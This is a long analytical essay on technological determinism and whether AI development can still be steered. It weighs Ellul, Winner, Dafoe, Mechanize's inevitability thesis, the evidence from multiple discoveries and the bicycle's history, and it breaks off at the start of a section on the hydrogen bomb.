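# Technological determinism and AI: can society still steer the technology?

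## What it means for a technology to be out of control

A common view of artificial intelligence (AI) is that it is too late to steer it, and people said much the same of earlier machines. Scholars call the general position technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. If this is true, laws and protests can help people adapt to a new technology but can do little about its arrival. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist.

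Writers use the image of the escaped horse to make quite different complaints about AI. *Washington is waking up to AI's risks about three years too late*, a news column from mid-2024, noted that Congress had not passed a single bill on AI and said, "The proverbial AI horse has left the barn, and it's running wild." *The Horse Has Bolted*, published by PortCalls, complains that nearly every online service now has some AI feature, which makes opting out difficult. Faster action by Congress would address the first complaint but would not by itself address the second. The PortCalls writer then asks how people can use the technology responsibly, which suggests that they still have some control over it.

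So it helps to pull the reasons apart. Behind the inevitability claim, the claim that a given technology will be built and used whatever anyone decides, there are at least six of them:

- Discovery follows a fixed path, and each invention arrives once its ingredients are ready, whoever happens to be working on it.
- A rival will go ahead, which makes holding back pointless or dangerous (the race argument).
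- Society already depends on the technology, and leaving it would cost each user more than staying, even if most would prefer an alternative (lock-in).
- Nobody can recall the copies: whoever has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run it on suitable hardware.
- Governments are too slow, a complaint that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *Legea AI a UE, depășită după doar doi ani*, relayed from The New York Times in autumn 2026.
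- The systems act on their own, so that even their makers do not decide everything they do.

The claim that technology follows a fixed path and the race argument, if sound, apply to machines that nobody has built yet. Dependence, copies beyond the developer's control, and systems that act on their own are problems with technology that already exists. A person could accept that all three problems are real and still refuse to build the next model. Slow government comes from how some legislatures work rather than from the technology itself.

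Writers often conflate several of these. *iMessage from Claude Mythos*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Indian Express, concerns an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, had released only to selected partners because it was skilled at finding security holes in software. The piece offers the race argument ("others will get there") and adds that people adapt to any capacity once it exists. Yet its headline is a plea for AI to slow down. These positions are consistent only if "too late" means too late for regulation that tries to catch up with the technology, not too late for everything.

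*How the State Built This AI Moment*, in The New Atlantis, objects to the image of a technology out of control. It argues that policymakers are the only actors with formal powers to regulate AI, yet the usual story casts them as ignorant latecomers who must take lessons from the companies before they act. This is a fair warning about who benefits from the story, but it doesn't settle whether the story is false.

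### Two theses under one name

Technological determinism combines two theses, though someone can accept either one without the other. The autonomy thesis is that technology develops by its own logic, largely regardless of what anyone wants. The social-effects thesis is that the technologies a society has determine how its people live.

Marx's line about the mills belongs to the social-effects thesis, as does the strong definition in the political theorist Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977). That definition holds that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Winner found very few thinkers who accepted this without qualification. One was the anthropologist Leslie White, who pictured a culture as three layers, each resting on the one below,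 with technology at the bottom, social organisation in the middle and philosophy on top. These accounts do not explain why technology itself changes.

A person can easily hold the autonomy thesis alone. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of determinism who by then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave an AI example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The main ideas for training neural networks existed long before they had much impact, because they needed cheap compute (computing power). Once compute was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone would probably have stumbled on the breakthroughs soon. On this account, a discovery will happen within a certain window of time, and it is hard to make it happen earlier or later than that. Someone who accepts all of this can still think that countries will use the discovery in very different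 ways.

An invention can also leave a society much as it was. Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a wheeled cart that ran on wooden rails. As Winner tells it, the engine remained a toy, and the cart was used only to wheel a god onto the stage in a play. Winner contrasts this ancient case with modern societies, which hurry inventions into use.

The social-effects thesis can also hold on its own. City planners laid out the straight boulevards of Paris in part so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. Dafoe calls this technological politics, in which people pursue political goals by building things that then constrain everyone who lives with them. The boulevards had large effects but were not autonomous. If anything, the original decision matters more in such cases because it is so hard to undo.

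People confuse the claim that AI will change society with the claim that nobody can control its development, and they infer each from the other. Even a good forecast that AI will disrupt the labour market does not show that nobody could have delayed or redesigned the technology. Evidence that AI research is unstoppable would not establish what sort of society will result.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, whose essay appeared in Smith's collection, instead distinguished three senses of technological determinism by what does the determining. In the nomological sense, the laws of nature determine the outcome. Once the machines exist, certain social practices follow regardless of people's norms. In the normative sense, people's own standards determine the outcome. A society comes to judge everything by efficiency and productivity instead of its ethical and political norms, so it adopts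 the most efficient machine. In the unintended-consequences sense, people choose freely but get results they neither foresaw nor wanted.

Only the nomological sense supports the inevitability claim. If a society judges machines only by their efficiency, it could start using other criteria. That may be very unlikely, but it would not break a law of nature. Unforeseen consequences are a reason to develop technology carefully, which assumes that someone has enough control to do so.

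### Technique that grows by itself

The best-known argument for autonomy comes from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, and it is mostly of the normative kind. Ellul wrote about what he called technique, meaning efficient methods of every sort, in offices and schools as well as factories. According to *Ellul and Technique*, he described technique as an ensemble so closely knit that a change in one element affects all the rest. He also held that its progress is self-augmenting, has no limits and tends to accelerate.

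Winner explains self-augmentation in practical terms, as the daily work of thousands of scientists and engineers who each improve some small thing, in a culture that admires them for it. No one plans the combined result. People remain inventive, wilful and idiosyncratic, and the process accommodates these traits.

Ellul thought that people still talk of happiness, liberty and justice, but treat these ends as already known and put their effort into finding the best means. As they develop techniques for doing things, they also develop techniques for measuring how well those work. Once both are in place, people have little left to decide, because they adopt whichever technique measures best. The person who seems to be choosing is, in Ellul's phrase, "a device for recording effects and results". He concluded that there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy.

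*In and Out of Control*, a paper on Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, calls Ellul's account naturalistic because, unlike Heidegger's, it states conditions under which technique displaces other values in modern societies. This is a strength of the account, but it also lets critics challenge it, since the conditions may not hold. For example, critics can check whether anyone argued about ends when a particular decision was made.

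Ellul's passage about the recording device also has a weak spot. He says that a person drops one method because it proves less efficient "from another point of view", which implies that efficiency can be judged from more than one. A car can be efficient in fuel, time, money or lives. No measurement can settle which of these to measure, so somebody chooses, perhaps without noticing.

Winner treats the idea more dispassionately. He uses "autonomous technology" as a label for all beliefs that technology has slipped out of human control. He calls the notion "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and then asks why so many level-headed people have held it. He answers that the ordinary picture of tool use no longer describes how people use technology. In that picture, a person starts with an end, selects an instrument, uses it, and judges the result by the original end. In a large technical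 system, hardly anyone goes through the whole sequence. Most people come in at the last stage, as consumers, with no say in what the system is for or how it works.

Those who work inside the system, or live by its measurements, adjust their ends to suit the means available, which Winner calls reverse adaptation. His best example is the American college entrance test of the 1970s. The test was scored by computer, so it could measure only what a student could express in pencil marks on a sheet within four hours, and students and teachers prepared for that. Teachers then told the testing organisation, according to one of its officials, that schools would not value writing and teachers would not ask for it unless the test required it. Nobody had decided that writing mattered less, but schools and teachers had adapted education to a test that was meant to serve it.

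Needs become tied to particular technologies in a similar way. People who want to get about come to want a car, and then to support motorways, refineries and everything else a car requires.

Winner's position is more modest than Ellul's. He denies that the car literally drives itself. Someone is at the wheel, but the relation between car and driver is not what people suppose. He grants that markets shape inventions, and he says that outcomes are not inevitable in any absolute sense. He describes a process of drift, and his account is quite convincing. Drift is hard to notice from inside, but the testing official did notice it, and a board that has dropped the essay can presumably bring it back.

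### The sociologists' reply, and Dafoe's

Two objections to determinism were already standard when Winner wrote. The first is methodological. Climate, religion, markets and politics also change societies, and societies shape their tools in turn, so nobody can isolate technology as the main cause. The second is moral and political. Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending whom Winner quotes, disliked all talk of man in the grip of his weapons: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." He thought such talk distracts from finding out who makes the decisions.

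A later generation in science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and technology get made, turned these objections into a research programme. They studied the records of how particular inventions came about and found people with interests and rival visions, many dead ends, and no Machine directing the process. The shape of the bicycle, for example, was not predetermined. This approach is called social constructivism, and its adherents came to use "technological determinism" mainly as an accusation.

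Dotson (2015) continues this line of criticism, focusing more on the belief that technologies are inevitable than on the technologies themselves. Identifiable social processes lead citizens to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and political debate is then limited to how to adapt. Dotson applies this argument to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley doctrine that inventors should not have to ask permission first. On this view, believing that a technology is inevitable helps to make it so. The belief can also serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, cited runaway technology as a partial excuse for the Nazi regime's crimes. But a belief that is convenient to the powerful may still be correct, so this line of criticism cannot replace examining the cases.

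As a doctoral student at Cornell, in one of the leading constructivist departments, Dafoe wanted to explain large historical patterns. His teachers told him that this was determinism and that no serious person believed it. He thought they had rejected too much. In a 2015 article, and again in his interview with 80,000 Hours, he treated determinism as a family of claims to be judged separately. The easiest to accept is technological politics. The second is technological momentum, the inertia a system gains once people have invested money and expertise in it, as American cities have in the car. He suspects that scholars overrate momentum and that the path taken was often simply the more viable one. The third is unintended consequences, where history follows neither a structure nor a plan and societies go from one surprise to the next. The fourth is that some long trends seem to continue whatever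 anyone does.

Dafoe's most useful observation is that scholars' conclusions about technology vary with the scale they study. Those who study it close up, through interviews and archives, tend to conclude that people decide. Those who study centuries or whole economies tend to find something more like determinism. Constructivists consider the second finding a mistake, because anything looks mechanical from far enough away. Dafoe thinks both groups may be right about their own scale. He imagines scientists of water, some of whom explain waves by wind and others by thrown stones, and a crank who notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The crank has found a real pattern but can't explain how the Moon causes it. For technology, Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism that could explain the large-scale pattern.

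The patterns he cites include Moore's law, the steady exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, and the recovery of the German and Japanese economies, which returned to their pre-war paths within about a decade of 1945. These regularities are striking, but they are poor evidence that human wishes do not matter, because chip makers wanted denser chips and Germans and Japanese wanted to recover. When everyone is pushing a trend along, we cannot tell from the trend whether people could have resisted it. His example of the agricultural revolution is better evidence, because farming spread even though the health and welfare of the median person probably fell for a very long time after people took it up.

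The point about scale also has a limit that matters for AI. A ten-year delay is barely visible over three centuries, but it may be most of what the people alive during it care about. The decisions now in dispute concern a handful of companies and governments over a few years. That is closer to the scale at which Dafoe himself says individuals matter.

He seems to accept this. He defends a moderate determinism, in which some efforts meet a counter-pressure that cancels them and others do not, and a reformer should find out which is which before making the effort. He also holds that a great deal can depend on the character of a few people at pivotal moments, and gives this as a reason for having joined DeepMind to advise its leaders. DeepMind builds frontier models (models at or near the highest general capability reached so far), and people who build them may find it comforting to think that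 someone would have built them anyway, though that does not make his argument wrong.

### What there is to steer

Steering a technology means deliberately changing whether, when, in what order, in what form or for what uses people develop it. One way to steer is restraint, a decision to delay, limit or give up something that one could have pursued. Steering therefore includes more than stopping a technology, though much of the dispute goes on as if the only alternatives were stopping it and submitting to it.

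Society can try to steer whether a technology is built, when, in what form and for what uses. Preventing it from being built is the hardest, because everyone able to build it has to abstain and keep abstaining. Delaying it is easier, because a single company can change its own schedule. Mint reported in *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* that Anthropic did this around the start of December 2026, when it put off its next model to improve safety and security. *Keep The Future Human* seeks to steer the form of AI. It argues for capping the compute that goes into AI systems, so that companies make smaller, specialised tools and do not build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-like abilities. The restricted release of Claude Mythos was an attempt to steer uses, since the selected partners were to find and fix security holes.

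Differential technological development means changing the order in which technologies arrive, by bringing protective ones forward so that they are ready when the dangerous ones appear. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which does not depend on the combustion engine and could in principle have been ready for the first cars, but drivers went without it for decades. A vaccine prepared before an outbreak works the same way. Dafoe says the whole field of AGI safety rests on this idea, because the field's work consists of putting more effort into safety than the market would on its own.

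He doubts that it can work often. Someone has to spot two viable paths at a moment when a little extra effort would decide between them, and then foresee where each leads. Even the next viable step is hard to spot, and anyone who could do it reliably would be rich. Predicting the consequences of a whole branch of technology is much harder. These doubts are a stronger objection to grand schemes for a different technological civilisation than to seatbelts, where the hazard is plain and the remedy cheap.

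A person can consistently believe that AGI is coming whatever happens and still work to change its date or its design. Even in its strongest form, the claim that AGI is inevitable means only that society cannot prevent it. People who say that "the horse has left the barn" usually want the claim to mean that society cannot change AGI's timing or design either.

The existence of a technology is weak evidence that nobody could have stopped it. Abandoned projects leave few traces, so a survey of existing technologies will always make technology look unstoppable. A developer's decision to hold back is also weak evidence of control if a competitor releases the same thing that month. To judge whether a technology is out of control, we need to know what would have happened if people had chosen differently, and how to answer that depends on why the technology is said to be out of control.

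Evidence that separate groups kept reaching the same result at about the same time would support the claim that technology follows a fixed path. An invention that lay within reach for decades without anyone making it, such as the seatbelt, is evidence against that claim. Assessing the race argument requires knowing whether the rival was really working on the technology, how close it was, and whether it would have continued had the other side stopped. If users are locked in, those who say they would rather leave will stay, and rules will not change their behaviour; a lasting fall in use after a new rule would be evidence against lock-in. If the concern is that copies have spread too widely to control, the relevant evidence is how many people can still get one and have the hardware to run it. If AI systems act on their own, there should be records of cases in which operators gave one instruction,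 the system did something else, and the operators could not stop it.

Both sides of the argument over whether governments act too slowly can already cite the same case. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The department needed no new law, and informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. A government can evidently interrupt the release of a frontier model. Whether that counts as steering depends on whether the models, who could use them, or what they could be used for had changed when access resumed.

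## The Mechanize essay: is the path of discovery fixed?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which eventually reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

The three founded Mechanize, a company that works towards automating the whole economy and sells simulated workplaces in which AI developers train their models. Their essay makes four claims:

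- People discover technologies rather than forging them. Each one depends on earlier ones, like the branches of a tree, and nobody designed the tree.
- Humanity does not control its technological trajectory. It can delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but it cannot give one up.
- Full automation is inevitable, because machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them.
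- Full automation is desirable, so people should hurry it along.

The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, and Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, accuses the company of using inevitability as a recruiting tactic. He adds that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it. But a person can expect an outcome and still want it sooner, or want to profit from it. Drago also has an interest in the debate, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI systems that each serve one person. His reply recommends such systems as an alternative to full automation.

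### Many inventors, one invention

The main evidence for a fixed path is that people working independently often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

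Sociologists call these cases multiples and have collected them for a century. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiples are the rule and that "singletons", discoveries made by only one person, are what needs explaining. One of his better arguments, reported by the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists worry constantly about being first, which suggests they know others are close behind. A singleton may therefore be a multiple in which one person finished first and the others stopped.

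Merton called this a "hypothesis", and an "apparently incorrigible" one, in a passage that *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) reproduces. Barnett and colleagues quote him on it as though he had established it.

In his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner built a fuller argument. He thought that technology advances along a single main path, and he gave three reasons: different people often make the same invention independently, technology rarely leaps ahead of its time (nobody was trying to get power from the atom in 1700), and engineers can often foresee the next few steps. He explained the sequence by saying that a society needs both the relevant knowledge and the material competence to build each technology, as a workable steam engine requires somebody who can bore an accurate cylinder.

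Heilbroner's constraints are real, but they only set the earliest date at which an invention is possible. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to an essay by the technology writer Brian Potter that (Roughly) Daily quotes. The Mechanize founders give an example with a much shorter delay. They infer from the chip maker NVIDIA's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But by then OpenAI was already spending heavily on this kind of model, so the example shows how quickly invention follows when someone is already funding the work and lacks only one ingredient.

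In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the writer Kevin Kelly writes that if Charles Darwin had died on his voyage, Alfred Wallace would now get the credit for natural selection. This seems right, but Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus's book on population and belonged to the same scientific culture. Their case shows that the discovery did not require both men. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if their society had taken no interest in the question, and the dispute over steering AI is mostly about what societies can do.

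### How many discoveries do people miss?

A list of multiples contains only things that somebody discovered, but to judge whether discovery is inevitable, we also need to know how often people fail to find something within their reach. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a way to estimate this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for an apple on a tree that holds 1,000 apples. Some apples are grabbed by one person, some by several, and many by nobody.

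If each discovery has λ independent discoverers on average, and they succeed by chance, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly *k* people make it:

$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

With λ = 1, the probability that nobody makes a given discovery is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. Another 37% of discoveries have a single discoverer, and the remaining 26% are multiples. Merton's list had 264 multiples, which happens to be the number the formula predicts for 1,000 reachable discoveries.

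| Independent discoverers | Predicted, per 1,000 discoveries | In Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not listed |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who later collected many more cases, concluded from this sort of fit that multiples arise by chance when many people each have a small probability of success. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with people missing more than a third of the discoveries within their reach.

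Merton's view that singletons are the exception requires a higher average. With λ = 1, singletons make up 58% of the discoveries people make. With λ = 3, people miss only 5%, and 84% of what they find is a multiple. But nobody can observe the top row of the table. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), which applies the same model to mathematical proofs, notes that its sample leaves out theorems that remain unproved.

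The bottom row is a problem for the model. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, checked four collections, including Merton's, and found a long tail in each: a few discoveries had far more discoverers than the Poisson formula allows. They still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but the long tail does little to support this. If half of all reachable discoveries attract 1.9 discoverers on average and the other half attract 0.1, the overall average is still 1, but the share that everyone misses rises from 37% to 53%, because extra discoverers working on popular problems don't make the neglected ones more likely to be solved.

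Their new data have weaknesses as well. Li and colleagues treat papers as multiples if each displaces the same earlier paper in later citations. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a single missing citation can move the underlying index from one end of its scale to the other. One of their examples also seems doubtful, because they count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, though Watson and Crick had seen results from Franklin's laboratory.

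Better evidence comes from studies that start with all the work in a field and measure how much of it somebody duplicated. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein model in a shared archive before publication, and about 2.9% of the proteins there had more than one independent discoverer. The figure for American patents was roughly 0.02%, based on formal disputes over who invented first.

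Clancy then asks what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing a typical paper's idea in any year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Important ideas are more likely to be found by someone else because more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins, for example, attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the annual chance is 10%, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the broad structure of human knowledge is robust but its finer details are not.

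This supports part of the Mechanize argument. Advanced AI is among the most conspicuous prizes in technology, so it probably belongs to the trunk. But it belongs there because so many people are pursuing it. Merton included this condition in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, where he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when knowledge and tools accumulate and a good number of investigators turn to the problem. In the formula, λ depends on how many people try, so if nobody works on something, λ is zero and the probability of missing it is 100%.

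Multiples are therefore almost no evidence about a technology that nobody funds. Gray and Bell could each work on a telephone with modest means, but only a few organisations can buy enough compute to train a frontier model. If those few decided to stop, λ would fall a great deal, at least until compute became cheap enough for others to take over.

### Societies that developed apart

The Mechanize founders also draw evidence from whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, monumental buildings and tax officials. If isolated societies keep developing the same things, a shared culture cannot be the explanation.

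Drago's counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the inventions that separate civilisations all reached. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built broad, straight roads, but none of them used carts. Historians usually explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. His wheelbarrow argument is stronger than his llama argument, which is not very convincing because a pack animal may well be better than a cart on a mountain path.

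A subtler problem is choosing which societies to compare. Maas notes in *No True Scotland* that if a society must have monumental buildings and a standing army to count as a civilisation, it is circular to report that all civilisations developed them. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex hierarchical society without writing. The surviving evidence is also biased towards things that last. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that dwarfed nearly anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down.

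Heilbroner might have given the Aztec comparison little weight. In a later essay that *No True Scotland* quotes, he wrote that technical change before capitalism looks "more contingent", because no "economic force field" was guiding it. On this view, the sequence holds where firms compete for profit, so it depends on the economic system as well as on nature.

Clancy describes two modern separations that provide a cleaner test. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and the share of their citations going to enemy papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two camps' papers also grew less alike with each year of the war, whereas if research followed a fixed path, both camps should have kept studying much the same things. American and Soviet mathematics also drifted apart during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem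 for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know, before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But it is not clear that American mathematics as a whole improved much after the reunion. The most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or both sides may have found them.

### How the bicycle got its shape

Even if a general capability is bound to arrive, its form may not be fixed. The standard example is the bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied in a 1984 paper that helped found social constructivism.

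In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel made it faster. Pinch and Bijker asked which groups cared about the machine and what each saw in it. Athletic young men thought it was daring, and the risk of a fall was part of its charm. Older men, and women, who were expected to ride in long skirts, thought it was dangerous. The same machine worked well for one group and badly for another, so there was no single best design.

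Makers responded with rival machines. Some moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front, and others built tricycles. In 1879 Henry Lawson introduced a low bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel, but it did not sell well. John Dunlop designed his air-filled tyre of 1888 to reduce vibration. Many people found the tyre ridiculous, and racing cyclists did not consider vibration much of a problem. Then riders with air tyres began to win races. Racing cyclists adopted the tyre to solve a different problem, speed, and the groups that had disagreed about the bicycle now wanted the same one. By about 1898, "bicycle" had come to mean a low machine with a chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

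A determinist can reply that this design won because it was faster and safer, and that its basic layout has lasted for over a century. Allan Dafoe suspects that the path taken was often the more viable one, which fits this case rather well. Still, the outcome took 19 years and depended on makers paying attention to people who could not or would not ride the high-wheeler. The bicycle's history shows that people had some freedom over form and timing, within limits set by engineering, but not that they could have kept the high-wheeler dominant.

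Langdon Winner had a different complaint about such studies. In a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, he objected that constructivists explain how a technology arose but show little interest in what it then does to people. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. Researchers look for the groups that took part in the dispute, so they can miss those who had no voice in it but must live with the result. A study of how companies design AI agents, for example, would find developers, investors and corporate customers negotiating over the product, but it might miss the clerk whose job the agent takes. The design would be a human choice, but most of the people it affects would have had no part in making it.

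The claim that people discover technologies rather than forge them is only partly right. Prerequisites limit what anyone can build at a given time, and if many people are looking for something valuable, somebody will probably find it. The evidence does not support the further claim that the order and manner of discovery are roughly fixed.

### Sooner or later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has stated a more careful version of the inevitability claim, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The condition would fail if humans went extinct or permanently halted research worldwide. The conjecture covers capabilities, such as fast personal transport, rather than particular machines, such as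 the penny-farthing.

Above all, the argument includes no dates. Suppose researchers have a constant chance of making a discovery, at a rate of *r* per year. The probability of making it within *T* years is $1-e^{-rT}$, which approaches certainty as *T* grows for any rate above zero. But the average wait is $1/r$ years, which is 10 years at a rate of 0.1 and 50 years at a rate of 0.02. The discovery is equally inevitable in both cases, but the difference would be enormous for most people now alive.

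The order in which technologies arrive can change too. Suppose a dangerous technology and a safeguard against it arrive independently, at rates *h* and *s*. The safeguard then comes first with probability $s/(s+h)$, which is 50% if the rates are equal. Doubling the effort on the safeguard raises this to 67%, and also halving the effort on the dangerous technology raises it to 80%. Both technologies still arrive eventually. This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002.

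In practice the two rates are seldom independent. Researchers may need to study a dangerous system before they can learn to make it safe, and slowing the hazard in one country may speed it up in another, which is the race argument. Drago says that nothing in principle forces tools for cyberattack to come before tools for defence. That may be true, but Claude Mythos was useful to defenders because it could find security holes, and attackers want that ability too.

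His best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar power when it could not compete with coal, and manufacturers learned to make it cheaply as they produced more. This took decades of subsidy, and the replacement had to provide much the same thing as fossil fuels, electricity. But the support changed which technology became cheap first.

Of Drago's examples, AI itself is the hardest for Mechanize to explain. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with wealthy donors who did not expect a return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can verify that estimate, but if the choices brought it closer at all, its date was not fixed. Barnett and colleagues partly accept this, since they say the one real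 choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it.

### Control, automation and the case for hurrying

Mechanize's founders claim that humanity does not control its trajectory, but they acknowledge two apparent counterexamples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price, and could refrain from human cloning because it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone an advantage. For them, the true test is a technology that has no substitute and gives a quick, decisive advantage, and their main example is the nuclear weapon.

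The essay's other examples are less apt. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but failed to hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, which spread over the internet anyway. In each case the technology already existed, and a government was trying to contain copies of it or limit its effects. Those failures are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to recall an AI model after release, but they have little bearing on whether the invention of the next one is inevitable.

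Drago calls the position unfalsifiable. If people give up a technology, the position's defenders can say that its advantage was never decisive, and if people build it, they can say this proves that it was. This is a fair criticism of how the essay treats the past. The founders could answer it by naming decisive technologies in advance, and they have done so with AI. That prediction is testable, though a single case would not establish a law of history.

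The journalist Garrison Lovely, who has a forthcoming book on the race to replace human workers, takes the opposite view. He argues that no technology is inevitable, not even one as tempting as AGI, because technology comes from deliberate human choices, and he points to technologies that people have given up. The role of human choice isn't enough to prove his claim, because millions of separate choices can add up to a very predictable result, as they do in rush-hour traffic.

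The founders may be right that no society will permanently forgo a technology with overwhelming and immediate advantages, but they have not shown it. They also allow that people might delay such a technology or regulate its use, which is a large part of steering. Their image of the stream makes these concessions look trivial. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that plenty of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, and that some of it has stayed frozen for over a million years.

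Mechanize's founders argue for full automation by comparing a better vacuum cleaner with cleaning robots. A person using the vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms without workers. The founders extend this to virtually every job. If research continues and the machines become good and cheap enough, someone will probably build them. Whether firms then use them for everything depends partly on taxes, liability, licensing and whether customers want a person, none of which is fixed by physics. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Prospect, treats the balance between automating human tasks and expanding what people can do as one of several choices that remain open.

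Drago makes a commercial case for the second option. Few people can advance the frontier of AI, so their choice of employer matters, and workers under threat will pay for tools that keep them competitive. But the employer usually decides between a tool and a replacement, and may not care which the worker would prefer. Drago also relied on the clumsiness of AI agents in 2025, an advantage for human workers that shrinks as agents improve. His alternative is possible, but he has not shown that it would succeed without legal support. The third claim therefore holds only as a forecast that companies will probably build systems that can replace most workers if development continues and governments do not intervene.

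The essay offers less argument for the claim that this would be desirable than for the other three. It promises material abundance, cures that extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Yet earlier in 2025 Barnett himself, in an article Drago quotes, put the chance that wages fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, state support and charity, as rich countries already redistribute a great deal of income. Drago replies that states redistribute partly because they need their citizens' work. Governments that live on oil revenue need it less, and many have treated their people badly.

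*Water Above the Ocean* raises the same worry from determinist premises. If the way a society produces things shapes how it treats its members, then an economy that needs no workers is a reason for alarm. The reply also uses the end of the British Empire to show why the way a change happens matters even when the outcome is fixed. India, Canada and Australia were all going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes.

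The same reply acknowledges that delay has victims too, such as people whom self-driving cars or new medicines would have saved. The case for hurrying therefore depends on whether the benefits of having the technology sooner outweigh the harm from having less time to prepare. The Mechanize founders list the benefits but hardly discuss the preparation. If automation is coming anyway, they and the engineers they hire can mainly make it come sooner, so this comparison is the part of the argument they most needed to make.

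## The hydrogen bomb: would a rival have built it anyway?

Mechanize's founders use nuclear weapons as their main example of a technology that no country could refuse. The hydrogen bomb is a better test of this claim than the first atomic bomb, because the American government debated whether to build it. Its scientific advisers recommended against it. Three months later, President Harry Truman overruled them on the grounds that a rival would build it anyway.

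An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to ignite fusion, the joining of light atoms such as deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, with no obvious upper limit. Scientists expected the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the Super", to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the atomic bombs of 1949.

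### From the first Soviet bomb to the second superpower's Super

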